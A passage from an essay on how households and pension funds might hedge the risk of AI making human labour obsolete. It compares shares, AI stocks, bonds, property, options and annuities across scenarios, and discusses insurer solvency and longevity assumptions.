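Massimo Massa and Andrei Simonov, in *Hedging, Familiarity and Portfolio Choice* (2006), found that Swedish investors did not hedge their income but tended to buy shares closely related to it, often in companies near their homes or in a line of business they knew. Massa and Simonov argue that this was not simply a mistake, because these investors had useful information and earned higher returns than they would have by hedging.

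In *Hedging Labor Income Risk* (2012), Sebastien Betermier and colleagues studied Swedish households that switched industries between 1999 and 2002. Households that moved to an industry with more volatile pay reduced the share of risky assets in their portfolios, by up to 35% for the largest increases in volatility. This fits what Catherine and colleagues later found in Swedish records.

The two studies measure different things. People with riskier pay may sensibly own fewer shares overall and still choose the wrong ones. Neither shows households buying assets because those assets would gain if their pay fell, as a hedge against the capital boom requires. A worker who reacts to the threat of AI as Betermier and colleagues describe would sell shares. That would help in an AI bust or a double loss, but leave the worker less protected if wages collapsed and shares surged.

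In Chen's model, AI shares are expensive because households buy them to protect themselves. If few real households do so, the high price more likely reflects hopes for very large profits that an AI bust would disappoint.

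## Choosing among broad shares, AI companies, bonds and property

If the capital boom and the double loss are equally likely, the 30-year-old should hold mostly shares once the cash reserve is in place, and the 55-year-old should hold no more than about 45% in shares. Both still have to decide which shares to buy and where to keep the rest of their savings.

The figures for the world share fund below come from the four scenarios. The other entries are rough judgements.

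| Asset | Ordinary growth | Capital boom | Double loss | AI bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World share fund | Grows as planned | Triples | Down 20% | Down 40% |
| AI and chip companies | May lag, because they start out expensive | Up perhaps fivefold | Down perhaps 50% | Down perhaps 70% |
| Stake in a private AI laboratory | Uncertain | Could gain most | Could still gain | Could become worthless |
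| Cash and short bonds | Small, steady return | Hold their value | Hold their value | Hold their value |
| Long bonds | Steady return | Fall if interest rates jump | Could go either way | Usually gain |
| Land and housing | Grow slowly | Scarce land gains, ordinary homes may not | Homes fall | Fall somewhat |
| Long-dated options to buy shares | Often expire worthless | Could pay many times their cost | Expire worthless | Expire worthless |

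The double loss is the hardest scenario to hedge because the asset most likely to gain in it, a stake in a privately held AI laboratory, is also the hardest to buy.

### How much AI a broad fund already holds

A world index fund owns shares in thousands of companies in proportion to their market value, often for a fee of less than 0.2% a year. When AI companies become more valuable, they automatically make up more of the fund. Of Dollars and Data's *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World* favours this approach over a concentrated bet on AI, which could be disastrous if AGI never arrives or costs too much to run. The article points out that AI shares are expensive because other investors expect the same future.

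Funds of American shares already depend heavily on AI. AI-driven companies make up more than a third of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, and seven technology companies produced over half of its gains in 2025, according to Gioino. If the 55-year-old's $270,000 of shares were 38% technology and communications, like those of the largest workplace pension funds, about $103,000 would be in those industries. A world fund holds less American technology, but it also owns the Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers that supply the AI industry.

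Even a broad fund might not triple in a boom, because faster growth can also raise interest rates, and investors then pay less today for future profits. Chow and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on share prices is ambiguous. In the simplest version of their model,

price / dividend = 1 / (interest rate − growth)

With impatience of 1% and a gamma of 2, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 5%, and shares cost 33 times dividends. If growth rises to 10%, the interest rate rises to 21% and shares cost only 9 times dividends. Dividends would have to rise 11-fold for share prices to triple. With a gamma of 1 the two effects cancel out, and with a lower gamma faster growth raises share prices. (One sentence in the paper states this condition the wrong way round, but its numerical example is right.)

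The calculation assumes everyone shares in the growth. In the capital boom most workers do not, so interest rates might rise much less. But the tripling depends on profits growing faster than the rate investors use to discount them.

### Buying more AI companies

A concentrated holding of AI and chip companies would be a good hedge if it gained whenever AI advanced faster than expected. Historically, however, an industry's success has been only weakly linked to its share returns. Across American industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between revenue growth and share returns averaged 0.21, and 0.04 after subtracting the results for the whole market.

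Chip shares have not followed AI progress closely either. From 2008 to 2021, their correlation with improvements on AI benchmarks was 0.17, against 0.15 for the S&P 500. Their correlation with growth in the size of AI models was higher, at 0.33 to 0.52, but the S&P 500's was 0.20 to 0.50. A simple basket of AI shares might therefore have a correlation with AI progress of 0.3 at best, and so account for only 9% of the variation in AI progress.

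These figures are a reason not to pay much extra for AI shares as a hedge. They are weaker evidence about a sudden leap in AI, because they come from about a dozen yearly observations before ChatGPT, when few companies depended on AI. They also measure AI progress, which could speed up for years before it reduced anyone's pay.

AI shares may also return less on average, since other investors want the same protection. Anyone who buys them on top of a broad fund is adding to a large position they already have.

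A stake in an AI laboratory would be a more direct hedge. Broad funds already own some of this business through Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta, which develops its own models. They also own Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. But these companies have other large businesses, so a laboratory's success would have a diluted effect on their share prices. Small investors generally have to use specialist funds to invest in a laboratory that is still private. These funds tend to charge high fees and can trade well above or below the value of what they own.

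Investors might not profit even if they own shares in the company that develops transformative AI. Chow and colleagues note that a government could nationalise the company, or that the company could have promised to give away profits above a certain level. They also compare AI with the early car industry, where an investor who bought shares in every car maker in 1900 would have missed Ford, which was founded three years later.

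### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

On 5 November 2026, after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia was down 9% and AMD 15% during the day's trading (The Korea Times (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*).

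The Democrats' victories raised investors' fears that governments would force pauses in data-centre construction, according to CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The bank UBS estimated that such pauses could put at risk about 30% of the capacity that America expected to add in 2028. The Korea Times also cites investors' doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record high.

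The slide continued on 25 November, when the Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4% (The Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026). By 1 December the S&P 500 was also in a correction and had lost its gains for the year (Faridi, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*, 2026). Three days later Nvidia fell another 7.4% because investors doubted that AI companies would earn enough to cover their infrastructure costs (EconoTimes, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*, 2026).

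The effect on workers depends on which worry mattered most. Limits on data centres would slow automation, so AI shares may have fallen on news that was good for wages, as a hedge against labour obsolescence should. A financing crisis would be worse, because it could start a recession in which people lost their jobs as well as their savings. A 10% fall in shares costs the 55-year-old $27,000, or 2.5% of total wealth, so the sell-off so far is much milder than the AI bust.

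### What interest rates reveal about AI

Chow and colleagues argue that transformative AI would raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). If so, long-term rates should start rising when investors begin to expect such AI. In a 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds meant either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong.

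Real interest rates tend to rise with expected growth, but by less than the simplest formula predicts. Across up to 89 countries, an extra percentage point of forecast growth goes with about half a point on real rates. A jump in growth from 1% to 30% would then add about 15 points to rates, instead of the 29 the formula implies. Growth forecasts explain no more than a tenth of the changes in rates.

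Real interest rates have risen a lot recently. The yield on a ten-year inflation-linked US government bond was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It averaged 2.18% in June 2026 and 2.78% in October (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026), and had reached 2.95% by early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed in September that most of the rise in ordinary ten-year yields since February came from real rates, not expected inflation. As recently as March, Halperin was discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

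A yield of 2.95% is far below the 31% that goes with 30% growth, but a modest chance of explosive growth would raise rates only a little. Suppose growth stays at 1% for five years, then either remains there or jumps to 30%. With a gamma of 1, a dollar due in ten years is worth 72% less to people if growth jumps than if it doesn't. The rise in yields since June has reduced the price of that dollar by about 7%. If AI were the only cause of the rise, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of a jump by about 10 percentage points.

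AI is unlikely to be the only cause of higher real interest rates. Heavier borrowing by the government, or by companies building data centres, could also raise them, even if investors expected AI to have ordinary effects on growth.

There is also direct evidence that AI progress lowers interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tracks US government bond yields around the dates of 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus to expect AGI sooner.

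In the simplest model, this means investors came to expect slower growth in spending, or thought that an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance had become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations that allow for faster growth. Good news about AI could make government debt safer, or shift wealth away from the people who buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's later work. They cannot tell which explanation is right. They also cite a study by Björkegren that found yields fell when companies released closed models but rose when they released models anyone could download. One speculative explanation is that investors care about who will receive the gains from AI as well as how large they are.

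Interest rates could rise or fall as labour obsolescence approached, so they are a poor signal for households deciding when to change their plans.

### Long and short bonds

When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. The longer a bond has until repayment, the more value it loses. The table shows how the price of bonds that pay 3% a year after inflation would change.

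| Real interest rate rises to | 2-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | down 2% | down 8% | down 17% |
| 6% | down 6% | down 22% | down 41% |
| 10% | down 12% | down 43% | down 66% |

At a yield of 31%, the 30-year bond would lose 90% of its value. A long bond is therefore risky in a capital boom, even though the government is almost certain to repay it. If yields fell instead, as they did around model releases, the gain would be small, because a fall of 0.1 percentage points adds about 2% to the bond's price.

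In the double loss, frightened savers might push interest rates down, which would help long bonds. But the American government gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's incomes, largely wages. If it lost that revenue, investors might demand higher rates, or the government might let inflation reduce the value of its debts. In an ordinary AI bust, rates usually fall and long bonds gain. In autumn 2026, however, real yields rose while AI shares fell. A ten-year inflation-linked bond bought in June would have lost about 6% of its price by December.

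An inflation-linked bond protects its owner against rising prices, because the repayment grows with the consumer price index. It protects against higher real interest rates only if the owner can hold it until it matures. In early December, an ordinary ten-year US bond yielded 5.07% and an inflation-linked one yielded 2.91% (EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026)). The ordinary bond will return more if inflation averages less than about 2.2% over the ten years. Few people can predict how AI will affect inflation over that period, so the inflation-linked bond is the safer choice for money needed for essentials.

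Lange warns about "phantom income" from inflation-linked bonds. The US government taxes the inflation adjustment each year, but the owner doesn't receive it until they sell the bond or it matures. Holding the bonds in a retirement account avoids this, but the owner may then face penalties for early withdrawals.

The 55-year-old has $330,000 outside shares. After setting aside $75,000 in cash, the household could divide the other $255,000 among inflation-linked bonds, with some maturing in each of the next ten years. At a real yield of 2.9%, these would provide about $29,700 a year. With the $12,000 of pay that remains after a collapse, the household would have almost the $42,000 a year it needs for essentials until 65. Rising interest rates wouldn't matter much, because the household would not have to sell any bond early. If pay holds up, it can reinvest the money as each bond matures.

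The younger household has little use for long bonds. It keeps safe money as a reserve for the next few months, and a 30-year bond could lose much of its value just when the household needed the money.

### Land and housing

According to Chow and colleagues, the prices of land and raw materials could soar if AI can replace workers but not them. They stress that this is highly uncertain. Higher interest rates would lower land prices, as they do share prices.

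For example, a house that earns $20,000 a year in rent, with rents rising 1% a year and a discount rate of 5%, is worth

$20,000 / (0.05 − 0.01) = $500,000

If the discount rate rises to 9%, the house is worth $250,000, and rents would have to double to restore its value. In the square-root example, income from land and other scarce inputs rose fivefold, which would more than offset the higher rate. But tenants who had lost 80% of their wages could not pay five times the rent. A site with a large electricity connection might gain far more than a suburban house, whose value depends partly on nearby jobs.

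Owning a home protects a household from rising rents, but it is a single property, with repair bills, taxes and high selling costs. Both households already have mortgages, so they have some exposure to property that their savings figures leave out. Buying a second house nearby would add to the same local risk. A property fund spreads the risk more widely, but funds that own offices could do badly if AI replaced office workers.

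A fixed-rate mortgage can be a hedge against rising interest rates. Someone who owes $1,500 a month for another 25 years has a debt worth about $233,000 at an interest rate of 6%. If rates rise to 9%, the same payments are worth $179,000, so the borrower has gained at the lender's expense. The gain helps only borrowers who can keep paying after they lose their job. If the mortgage has a variable rate, as many do outside the United States, the monthly payments rise instead.

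### Options on a boom

Call options are the only asset here that could pay enough to replace a young worker's lost wages. A call option gives its owner the right to buy shares at a set price until a set date. If the shares never rise above that price, the owner loses only what they paid for the option.

Suppose a broad fund costs $100, and a standard option-pricing formula assumes 20% volatility, interest of 4.9% and dividends of 1.2%.

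| Two-year option to buy at | Approximate cost | Value if shares triple within two years | Value if they triple over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $6.90 | $180 | $24 |
| $200 | $0.19 | $100 | $0 |

The 30-year-old would lose $896,000 of human capital in a capital boom, and about $1,700 of options with a $200 strike price would replace it. In practice, these options might be hard to find and cost much more. With 30% volatility in the formula, they would cost about $1.80 each, or $16,000 in total. The household would also have to buy new ones every two years.

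The last column shows how the hedge could fail even if the forecast was right. Shares that triple over six years rise by about 44% in the first two, so the $200 options expire worthless. If the household then kept buying new options with a strike price of twice the current share price, those would expire worthless too. The $120 options would pay out, but buying enough of them to replace all the lost pay in a sudden boom would cost about $36,000 every two years, or 30% of the household's take-home pay.

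Options also pay nothing in a double loss. A household that understands them could spend a few hundred dollars a year on distant options without much harm, but they should not replace its cash or share fund.

### What the choice does to total wealth

The next table includes human capital and assumes that savings outside shares keep their value. Each figure is the change in total wealth compared with ordinary growth. For AI companies, the table uses the rough guesses from the first table: up fivefold, down 50% and down 70%.

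| Household and savings | Capital boom | Double loss | AI bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55, 32% in broad shares | down 1% | down 39% | down 12% |
| Aged 55, 45% in broad shares | up 14% | down 41% | down 14% |
| Aged 55, 80% in broad shares | up 52% | down 45% | down 22% |
| Aged 55, 45% in AI companies | up 64% | down 48% | down 22% |
| Aged 30, 55% in broad shares, the rest in cash | down 72% | down 77% | down 11% |
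| Aged 30, all in broad shares | down 68% | down 77% | down 11% |
| Aged 30, all in AI companies | down 59% | down 79% | down 13% |

Raising the older household's equity share from 45% to 80% adds 39 percentage points in a boom and subtracts 4 in a double loss. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the 4 points matter more, because the household would be so much poorer after a double loss that each dollar would be about 26 times as valuable to it as after a boom. Swapping its broad fund for AI companies has much the same drawback, with a larger loss if the gains from AI go to private companies.

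The younger household loses most of its wealth in either collapse, whatever it buys. Putting everything into AI companies instead of a broad fund would leave it $100,000 richer after a boom and $15,000 poorer after a double loss. With a gamma of 5, each dollar is at least 5.7 times as valuable in the double loss as in the boom, so losing $15,000 there is as bad as losing $85,500 or more in the boom. That leaves AI companies with at most a small advantage, which disappears once the AI bust is included. A broad fund is the better choice for both households, and the 30-year-old would gain more from adding to it every month than from picking the right companies.

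### People who work for AI companies

The advice is different for people whose employer builds AI. Jonny Jonson, a wealth adviser quoted by Gioino, says some early employees have paper gains of 20 times or more. Their salary, bonus and career depend on the same company, so they could lose their job and most of their savings together. Jonson adds that later hires at OpenAI and Anthropic worry that a single company will win the whole market.

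Suppose an engineer has the same future pay as the 30-year-old and $500,000 of shares in their employer. Those shares would rise fivefold if the employer wins the race, and fall 80% if it loses or if AI shares crash. In the AI bust, the engineer's pay falls by 40%, much more than the average worker's. The table ignores tax.

| | Keeps the employer's shares | Switches to a broad fund |
|---|---|---|
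| Capital boom, employer wins | up 68% | up 6% |
| Capital boom, another company wins | down 80% | up 6% |
| AI bust | down 52% | down 40% |

Selling may trigger a large tax bill, and staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. When they can sell, the case for moving most of the money into a broad fund is strong. A 30-year-old needs about $448,000 in such a fund to replace the pay lost in a capital boom. This engineer is one of the few young workers who already have that much, and keeping the shares would risk it on one company.

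## Deciding whether and when to buy an annuity

A ladder of inflation-linked bonds could pay for the 55-year-old's essentials until 65, but nobody knows how many years the household would have to cover after that. An annuity solves this by paying for as long as the buyer lives. But an annuity that pays a fixed income gains nothing when shares triple, and its buyer will regret the timing if interest rates jump a year later. Neither household should buy one now. The older one should probably start buying at about 65, in stages, and with only part of its savings.

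### How insurers price an annuity

Suppose 100 people aged 85 each put $10,000 into a pool that earns 2% a year. A year later the pool holds $1,020,000. If ten of them have died, the other 90 get $11,333 each, a return of 13%. If they had invested alone at 2%, each would have had $10,200. The extra money comes from the people who died, so their heirs get nothing from the pool.

An annuity works like this pool, repeated every year until the last buyer dies. The fair price of $1 a year for life is

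price = p₁ / (1 + r) + p₂ / (1 + r)² + p₃ / (1 + r)³ + …

where r is the interest rate, p₁ is the chance that the buyer is still alive after one year, p₂ after two years, and so on. Higher interest rates make an annuity cheaper, and longer lives make it more expensive.

*Longevity Risk, Retirement Savings, and Financial Innovation* (Cocco and Gomes, 2011) calculates the price of an annuity that pays a 65-year-old American man $1 a year for life, at a real interest rate of 2%. The price rose from $10.50 in 1970 to $13.50 in 2007 because men's life expectancy at 65 rose from 13 years to 17.5. A man with $100,000 could have bought about $9,500 a year in 1970 and about $7,400 a year in 2007. If he had managed the money himself and wanted it to last until he was 100, he could have spent only $4,000 a year.

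Real annuities pay less than this because insurers have costs and healthy people are the most eager to buy. Someone in poor health usually shouldn't buy one at the standard price.

### Buying before or after AI changes the terms

AI could change interest rates and lifespans. We can compare the effects by replacing the life annuity with a fixed number of yearly payments. The table shows the yearly payments that $100,000 buys, after inflation.

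| Real interest rate | Payments expected to last 25 years | 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4,000 | $3,125 |
| 2% | $5,120 | $4,260 |
| 2.9% | $5,680 | $4,840 |
| 6% | $7,820 | $7,100 |

Someone who buys an annuity at 2% just before rates rise to 6% locks in $5,120 a year, compared with $7,820 if they had waited. If rates stay at 2% and people start living seven years longer, the early buyer does better, because a later buyer gets only $4,260. If both happen, waiting still gives a higher income, because a rise in rates of about 1.3 percentage points is enough to offset the seven extra years.

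That favours waiting only if rates are likely to rise. They might fall, as they did around AI model releases in Andrews and Farboodi's study. In the worst case for a late buyer, rates drop to zero, people live longer and the income is only $3,125.

A household that waited from June to early December 2026 to buy an annuity would have got 9% more income from $100,000, if the rise in ten-year real yields over that period applied to all 25 payments. It would have gained this only if it had kept the money in cash or short bonds rather than long bonds.

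The cost of waiting to buy an annuity rises with age. If 1.5% of buyers die in the year after they turn 65, someone who delays by that year misses a 1.5% boost from the pool. A rise in interest rates of 0.13 percentage points would make up for that. At 85 the boost is about 10%, and no plausible rise in rates would make up for missing it. So it is reasonable to wait a few years at 65, but not indefinitely.

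Living longer is a greater financial risk for people who have lost their wages. Cocco and Gomes model workers who can buy "longevity bonds", which gain value when survival rates improve faster than expected. For men, access to these bonds is worth 2% of retirement wealth if future lifespans are as uncertain as official US projections imply, and 5.6% if they are as uncertain as the less conservative British projections imply. If pensions are also cut as people live longer, the figure rises to 9.6%.

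These gains are fairly small because workers in the model can adapt in other ways. Lifespans lengthen gradually, so workers can save more and retire later. In the simulations, those who retire at 65 expect to live another 16.5 years on average, and those who keep working expect another 23.7. After labour obsolescence, a person could neither save more nor retire later, so protection against a long life would probably be worth more than Cocco and Gomes estimate. They found no liquid market for longevity bonds, so annuities are the closest substitute a household can buy.

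### What a fixed income will buy

Most American annuities pay a fixed number of dollars. At roughly the bond yields of early December 2026, 5% before inflation and 2.9% after it, $100,000 would buy 25 years of one of these incomes, in today's money:

| | Inflation-linked | Fixed, if inflation is 2% | Fixed, if inflation is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5,680 | $7,100 | $7,100 |
| After 10 years | $5,680 | $5,820 | $3,960 |
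| After 20 years | $5,680 | $4,770 | $2,210 |

A fixed annuity pays more at first than an inflation-linked one, but its payments are worth less by the time the buyer is 85. It would be a poor hedge if a government that had lost revenue from taxes on wages let prices rise. Inflation-linked annuities are available in Britain but hard to find in the United States. Some American contracts instead raise the payment by a set percentage each year, which helps only if inflation stays near that figure.

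Even an inflation-linked annuity can fall behind a retiree's costs in a capital boom. Suppose rents and the cost of human care double because rich shareholders compete for them, while AI makes everything else 40% cheaper. If the average household spends 30% of its budget on rent and care, the price index rises by only 2%, and so do the annuity payments. A retiree who spends 60% on rent and care faces a 44% rise in costs. Owning a home removes much of this risk, but not the part from care.

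### Choosing a type

An immediate annuity pays at once, so buying one takes a lot of money out of shares. A deferred annuity costs much less because the income starts years later, and many buyers die before then. *Putting the pension back in 401(k) retirement plans* (Horneff, Maurer and Mitchell, 2020) gives quotes from January 2018 for $50,000 paid at 65. From age 85, a woman would receive $17,000 a year for life and a man $20,600. Invested at 3%, the $50,000 would grow to about $90,000 in 20 years. If half the buyers had died by then, there would be about $180,000 for each survivor.

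In Horneff and colleagues' life-cycle model, people do best if they put 8–15% of their workplace pension pot into such an annuity at 65. This makes them better off by the equivalent of 5–20% of the average pot. Putting in a flat 10% is nearly as good, except for people with much shorter life expectancies, who lose out because the annuity is priced for people in average health. In the model, this problem goes away if only people with at least $65,000 in their accounts buy one.

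If the 55-year-old's pot is still $600,000 at 65, the recommended amount is $48,000 to $90,000. At the woman's quote, that would buy between $16,300 and $30,600 a year from 85. The rest of the pot could stay in shares and bonds, so the household would keep most of its hedge against a capital boom. A deferred annuity also protects better against longer lives. If payments expected to stop at 90 go on until 97, an immediate annuity bought at 65 gains about 20% in value, while one that starts at 85 more than doubles.

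Horneff and colleagues assume that everybody buys at retirement and that annuity rates don't change, because letting them vary would have made the model too hard to solve. Their 8–15% is therefore a guide to how much to buy, but not when to buy it. Inflation can also erode the income for 20 years before the first payment arrives. At 2% a year, the woman's $17,000 would be worth $11,400 in today's money at 85, and at 6% only $5,300.

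An investment-linked annuity keeps the buyer's money in a fund and still pools the risk of a long life. The insurer sets the first payment by assuming a rate of return, then adjusts it every year:

next payment = this payment × (1 + fund's return) / (1 + assumed return)

With an assumed return of 2%, $100,000 might buy a first payment of $5,120. If the fund held shares that tripled in value, the income would rise to about $15,400. In a double loss it would fall to $4,100, and in an AI bust to $3,100. This is the only type of annuity that gains from a boom, but the income is too unreliable to pay for food and heating. High fees can also use up much of what the buyer gains from pooling.

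Americans can get a larger inflation-linked annuity from the government by claiming Social Security, the public pension, later. Someone due $24,000 a year at 67 who waits until 70 gives up $72,000 and receives an extra $5,760 a year for life. At a 2.9% real interest rate, $72,000 would buy only about $4,800 a year for 20 years. But taxes on wages pay for most of Social Security, so if wages collapsed, benefits would depend on Congress finding money elsewhere.

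Buying in stages reduces the risk of choosing a bad moment. Suppose a household spends $20,000 a year on annuities for five years, and the terms change after the second purchase. Ignoring the fact that later purchases cover fewer years, the results are:

| | All at once, before the change | In five stages | All at once, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates rise from 2% to 6% | $5,120 | $6,740 | $7,820 |
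| Lives lengthen from 25 to 32 payments | $5,120 | $4,610 | $4,260 |

Buying an annuity in stages rules out both the best and the worst result. A fixed schedule also stops a household from putting the decision off. Horneff and colleagues cite Previtero's finding that people are much less likely to choose an annuity after shares have done well, which is when their shares would buy the most income.

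### Whether the insurer will still be able to pay

An annuity bought at 65 may have to pay until 2070 or later, and the buyer usually can't get out of it if the insurer weakens. Insurers have little room for losses. Retirement Income Journal's *How Leveraged Are Bermuda Triangle Life Insurers?* gives the example of a company that invests $100 billion of reserves and might have a surplus of only $5 billion, which a 5% investment loss would use up.

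Life insurers used to hold mostly publicly traded government and corporate bonds. They now also own a lot of private credit, which is debt that companies raise directly from investment firms and insurers. It pays more, but it is hard to value and hard to sell quickly.

Estimates of how much private credit US life insurers own depend on the definition. *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* (Powell and Morris, 2026) counts direct loans and some privately rated structured debt, and estimates that they make up about 6% of insurers' general-account assets. Barclays estimates that private credit makes up about 10% of total assets, and possibly more than 15% at insurers linked to private equity firms (PYMNTS, *Insurance Sector's Private Credit Ties Has Investors Concerned*). Moody's used a broader category that covers debt with only a private rating, no outside rating or no observable market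 price. Insurers held $807 billion of this debt at the end of 2025, or 20% of their fixed-income holdings (Bloomberg, *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit*, 2026).

If the insurer with a $5 billion surplus has 20% of its investments in such debt, a 25% loss on that debt would wipe out the surplus, but if it has only 6%, it would take an 83% loss. Choosing a big company doesn't avoid the problem. Reinsurance News reports that the ten largest life insurers hold 44% of this debt but only 24% of the industry's fixed-income investments.

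American insurers have put some of their money into AI by buying debt from data-centre projects that were rated investment grade before the buildings were finished, according to Lucas (2026), in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulators, is checking whether those ratings are justified. Since January 2026 it has been able to override a rating that is more than three notches from its own assessment. The insurer would then have to hold more capital against the debt. Lucas gives no total for these holdings, so it is hard to say how much damage an AI bust would do.

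An annuity could fail in the same crash that hits the buyer's shares. In September 2026 the Bank of England warned of a growing risk that connected weaknesses in the financial system would turn into losses, and its concerns included AI and debt (Seers and Milliken, 2026, *Bank of England Sees Growing Risk That Dangers From AI and Debt*). Insurers could make such losses worse by selling at the same time. *Assessing Life Insurers’ Interconnectedness Through Corporate Credit Investments* (Meisenzahl, Polacek and Overpeck, 2026) cites evidence that insurers with similar portfolios tended to sell the same bonds in the 2008 crisis, which drove prices down further.

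Buyers also can't easily see what backs their income. Insurers pass some of their annuity obligations to reinsurance vehicles in Bermuda, a market that has quadrupled since 2021. Most of these vehicles don't reveal what they own, according to *Private credit backs your clients' annuities, but disclosure is thin* (Rosanes, 2026).

None of this means that insurers are likely to fail. The NAIC's brief *How State Insurance Regulators are Responding to Growth in CLOs* (2026) reports that insurers hold $277 billion of CLOs, which are bundles of company loans and one of the more complex assets. That is only 3.1% of insurers' cash and investments, and about 80% of it is investment grade. Insurers must also disclose more about their private investments from 2026. KBRA's *Private Credit and Life Insurer Solvency* argues that owning private credit does not by itself put an insurer at risk of insolvency.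 That is a fair point, although KBRA is a rating agency and earns money from private ratings.

Longer lives could threaten insurers more than bad loans would. If AI lengthened lives so that insurers expected to pay annuities for 32 years instead of 25, the cost of existing annuities would rise by 20% at a 2% interest rate, four times the surplus in the example. Insurers that also sell life insurance would recover some of this because they would pay death benefits later. But a buyer who locked in a good price before lives lengthened would depend on a company losing money on every such contract.

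If an American insurer fails, state guaranty funds take over the payments up to a limit, which in most states is $250,000 of present value per person. At 2% interest, that covers about $12,800 a year for 25 years. A household that wants more income is safer buying it from several insurers. The funds raise most of their money after a failure by charging the surviving insurers, so they are better suited to one bankruptcy than to many. Dayen (2026) objects in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that this arrangement lets private equity firms load their insurers with bad loans and leave others to pay. KBRA replies that the accusation goes well beyond the evidence. Britain's scheme covers annuities in full.

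### Who gains in each scenario

Suppose a 65-year-old has $100,000 and one of the four scenarios happens soon. The table shows the yearly income, after inflation, from buying an inflation-linked annuity now and from holding cash or shares and buying one later. The calculations use 25 payments and a real interest rate of 6% after a capital boom, 1% after an AI bust and 2% otherwise.

| | Buy now | Wait in cash | Wait in shares | Half now, half in shares |
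|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | $5,120 | $5,120 | $5,120 | $5,120 |
| Capital boom | $5,120 | $7,820 | $23,500 | $14,300 |
| Double loss | $5,120 | $5,120 | $4,100 | $4,610 |
| AI bust | $5,120 | $4,540 | $2,720 | $3,920 |

In ordinary growth, the annuity benefits people who live unusually long, at the expense of those who die early. It compares worst with shares in a capital boom, when someone who kept shares could later buy more than four times the income. In a double loss, the annuity provides 25% more income than keeping shares and buying later. If people also live longer, the late buyer's income drops to $3,400 and the annuity's advantage rises to 50%. The advantage is largest in an AI bust, as long as the insurer hasn't lent too much to the companies that crashed.

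A retiree no longer has pay to lose, so missing the boom is disappointing but not ruinous. The retiree can sensibly cover essentials with Social Security and an annuity and keep the rest invested. The 55-year-old still has $487,000 of future pay at risk and needs the shares and bonds for now. For the 30-year-old, an annuity would tie up money the household needs as a cash reserve and a hedge.

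## Resetting a pension fund's actuarial assumptions

A defined benefit pension fund makes much the same promise as an insurer that sells annuities. To value that promise today, the fund's actuaries have to assume how long members will live, what interest rates and inflation will be, how fast pay will grow, how many people will contribute and when they will retire. They also have to judge whether the employer could make up a shortfall.

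Labour obsolescence would push these assumptions in different directions. AI that can do nearly all work might also speed up medical research, and longer lives make pensions more expensive, while higher interest rates would make them cheaper. Assumptions about longevity and interest rates matter most to a fund that has closed to new members. For pensions that rely on workers' contributions, a fall in those contributions is a greater risk.

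### How much AI could add to lifespans

In 2025 the consultancy WTW estimated how much various advances could add to British life expectancy over the next decade if AI helped bring them about.

| Advance | Added life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Screening for many cancers at once | 2 months |
| A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease | up to 3 months |
| Cancer treatment that works twice as well | 6 months |
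| Half as many deaths from surgery | under 1 month |
| Half as much progression of diabetes | 6 months |
| Better diet and exercise | 1 year |
| Far fewer deaths on waiting lists | 4 months |

These gains add up to nearly three years at most, and about a third of that comes from diet and exercise, which a health app can only encourage. WTW calls the figures crude and warns that some of the gains may overlap. It concludes that a gain of about two years is feasible and would add roughly 10% to a typical scheme's liabilities, the present value of the pensions it has promised.

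WTW also considers a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could deliver a century of medical progress in a decade. In standard British projections, a 65-year-old's remaining life expectancy rises from about 23 years to about 30 over the next century. If that rise took only ten years, liabilities would increase by about 25%, to 125. WTW thinks a smaller gain is more likely. Compared with 23 yearly payments, 25 are worth about 7% more and 30 about 22% more at a 2% interest rate, so both of WTW's estimates may be slightly high.

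Obsolescence could also shorten lives. WTW lists job displacement, less active lifestyles and wider health inequalities as ways AI might do this. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck* cites research showing that, among American men born in 1940, the richest tenth could expect to live 12 years longer than the poorest tenth. Part of that gap exists because poor health reduces what people earn, so losing a career would shorten a life by far less than 12 years.

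The saving to a pension fund would be smaller still. Suppose obsolescence shortens the lives of members who are still working by a year, and these members account for 30% of the fund's liabilities. At WTW's rate of about 5% of liabilities for each year of life, the fund would save about 1.5% of its total liabilities. A new cancer drug would lengthen the lives of pensioners as well as workers, so longer lives are a greater concern for the fund than shorter ones.

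### Why forecasts fitted to the past would miss it

Many actuaries forecast death rates with the Lee-Carter model, which describes the death rate at each age as

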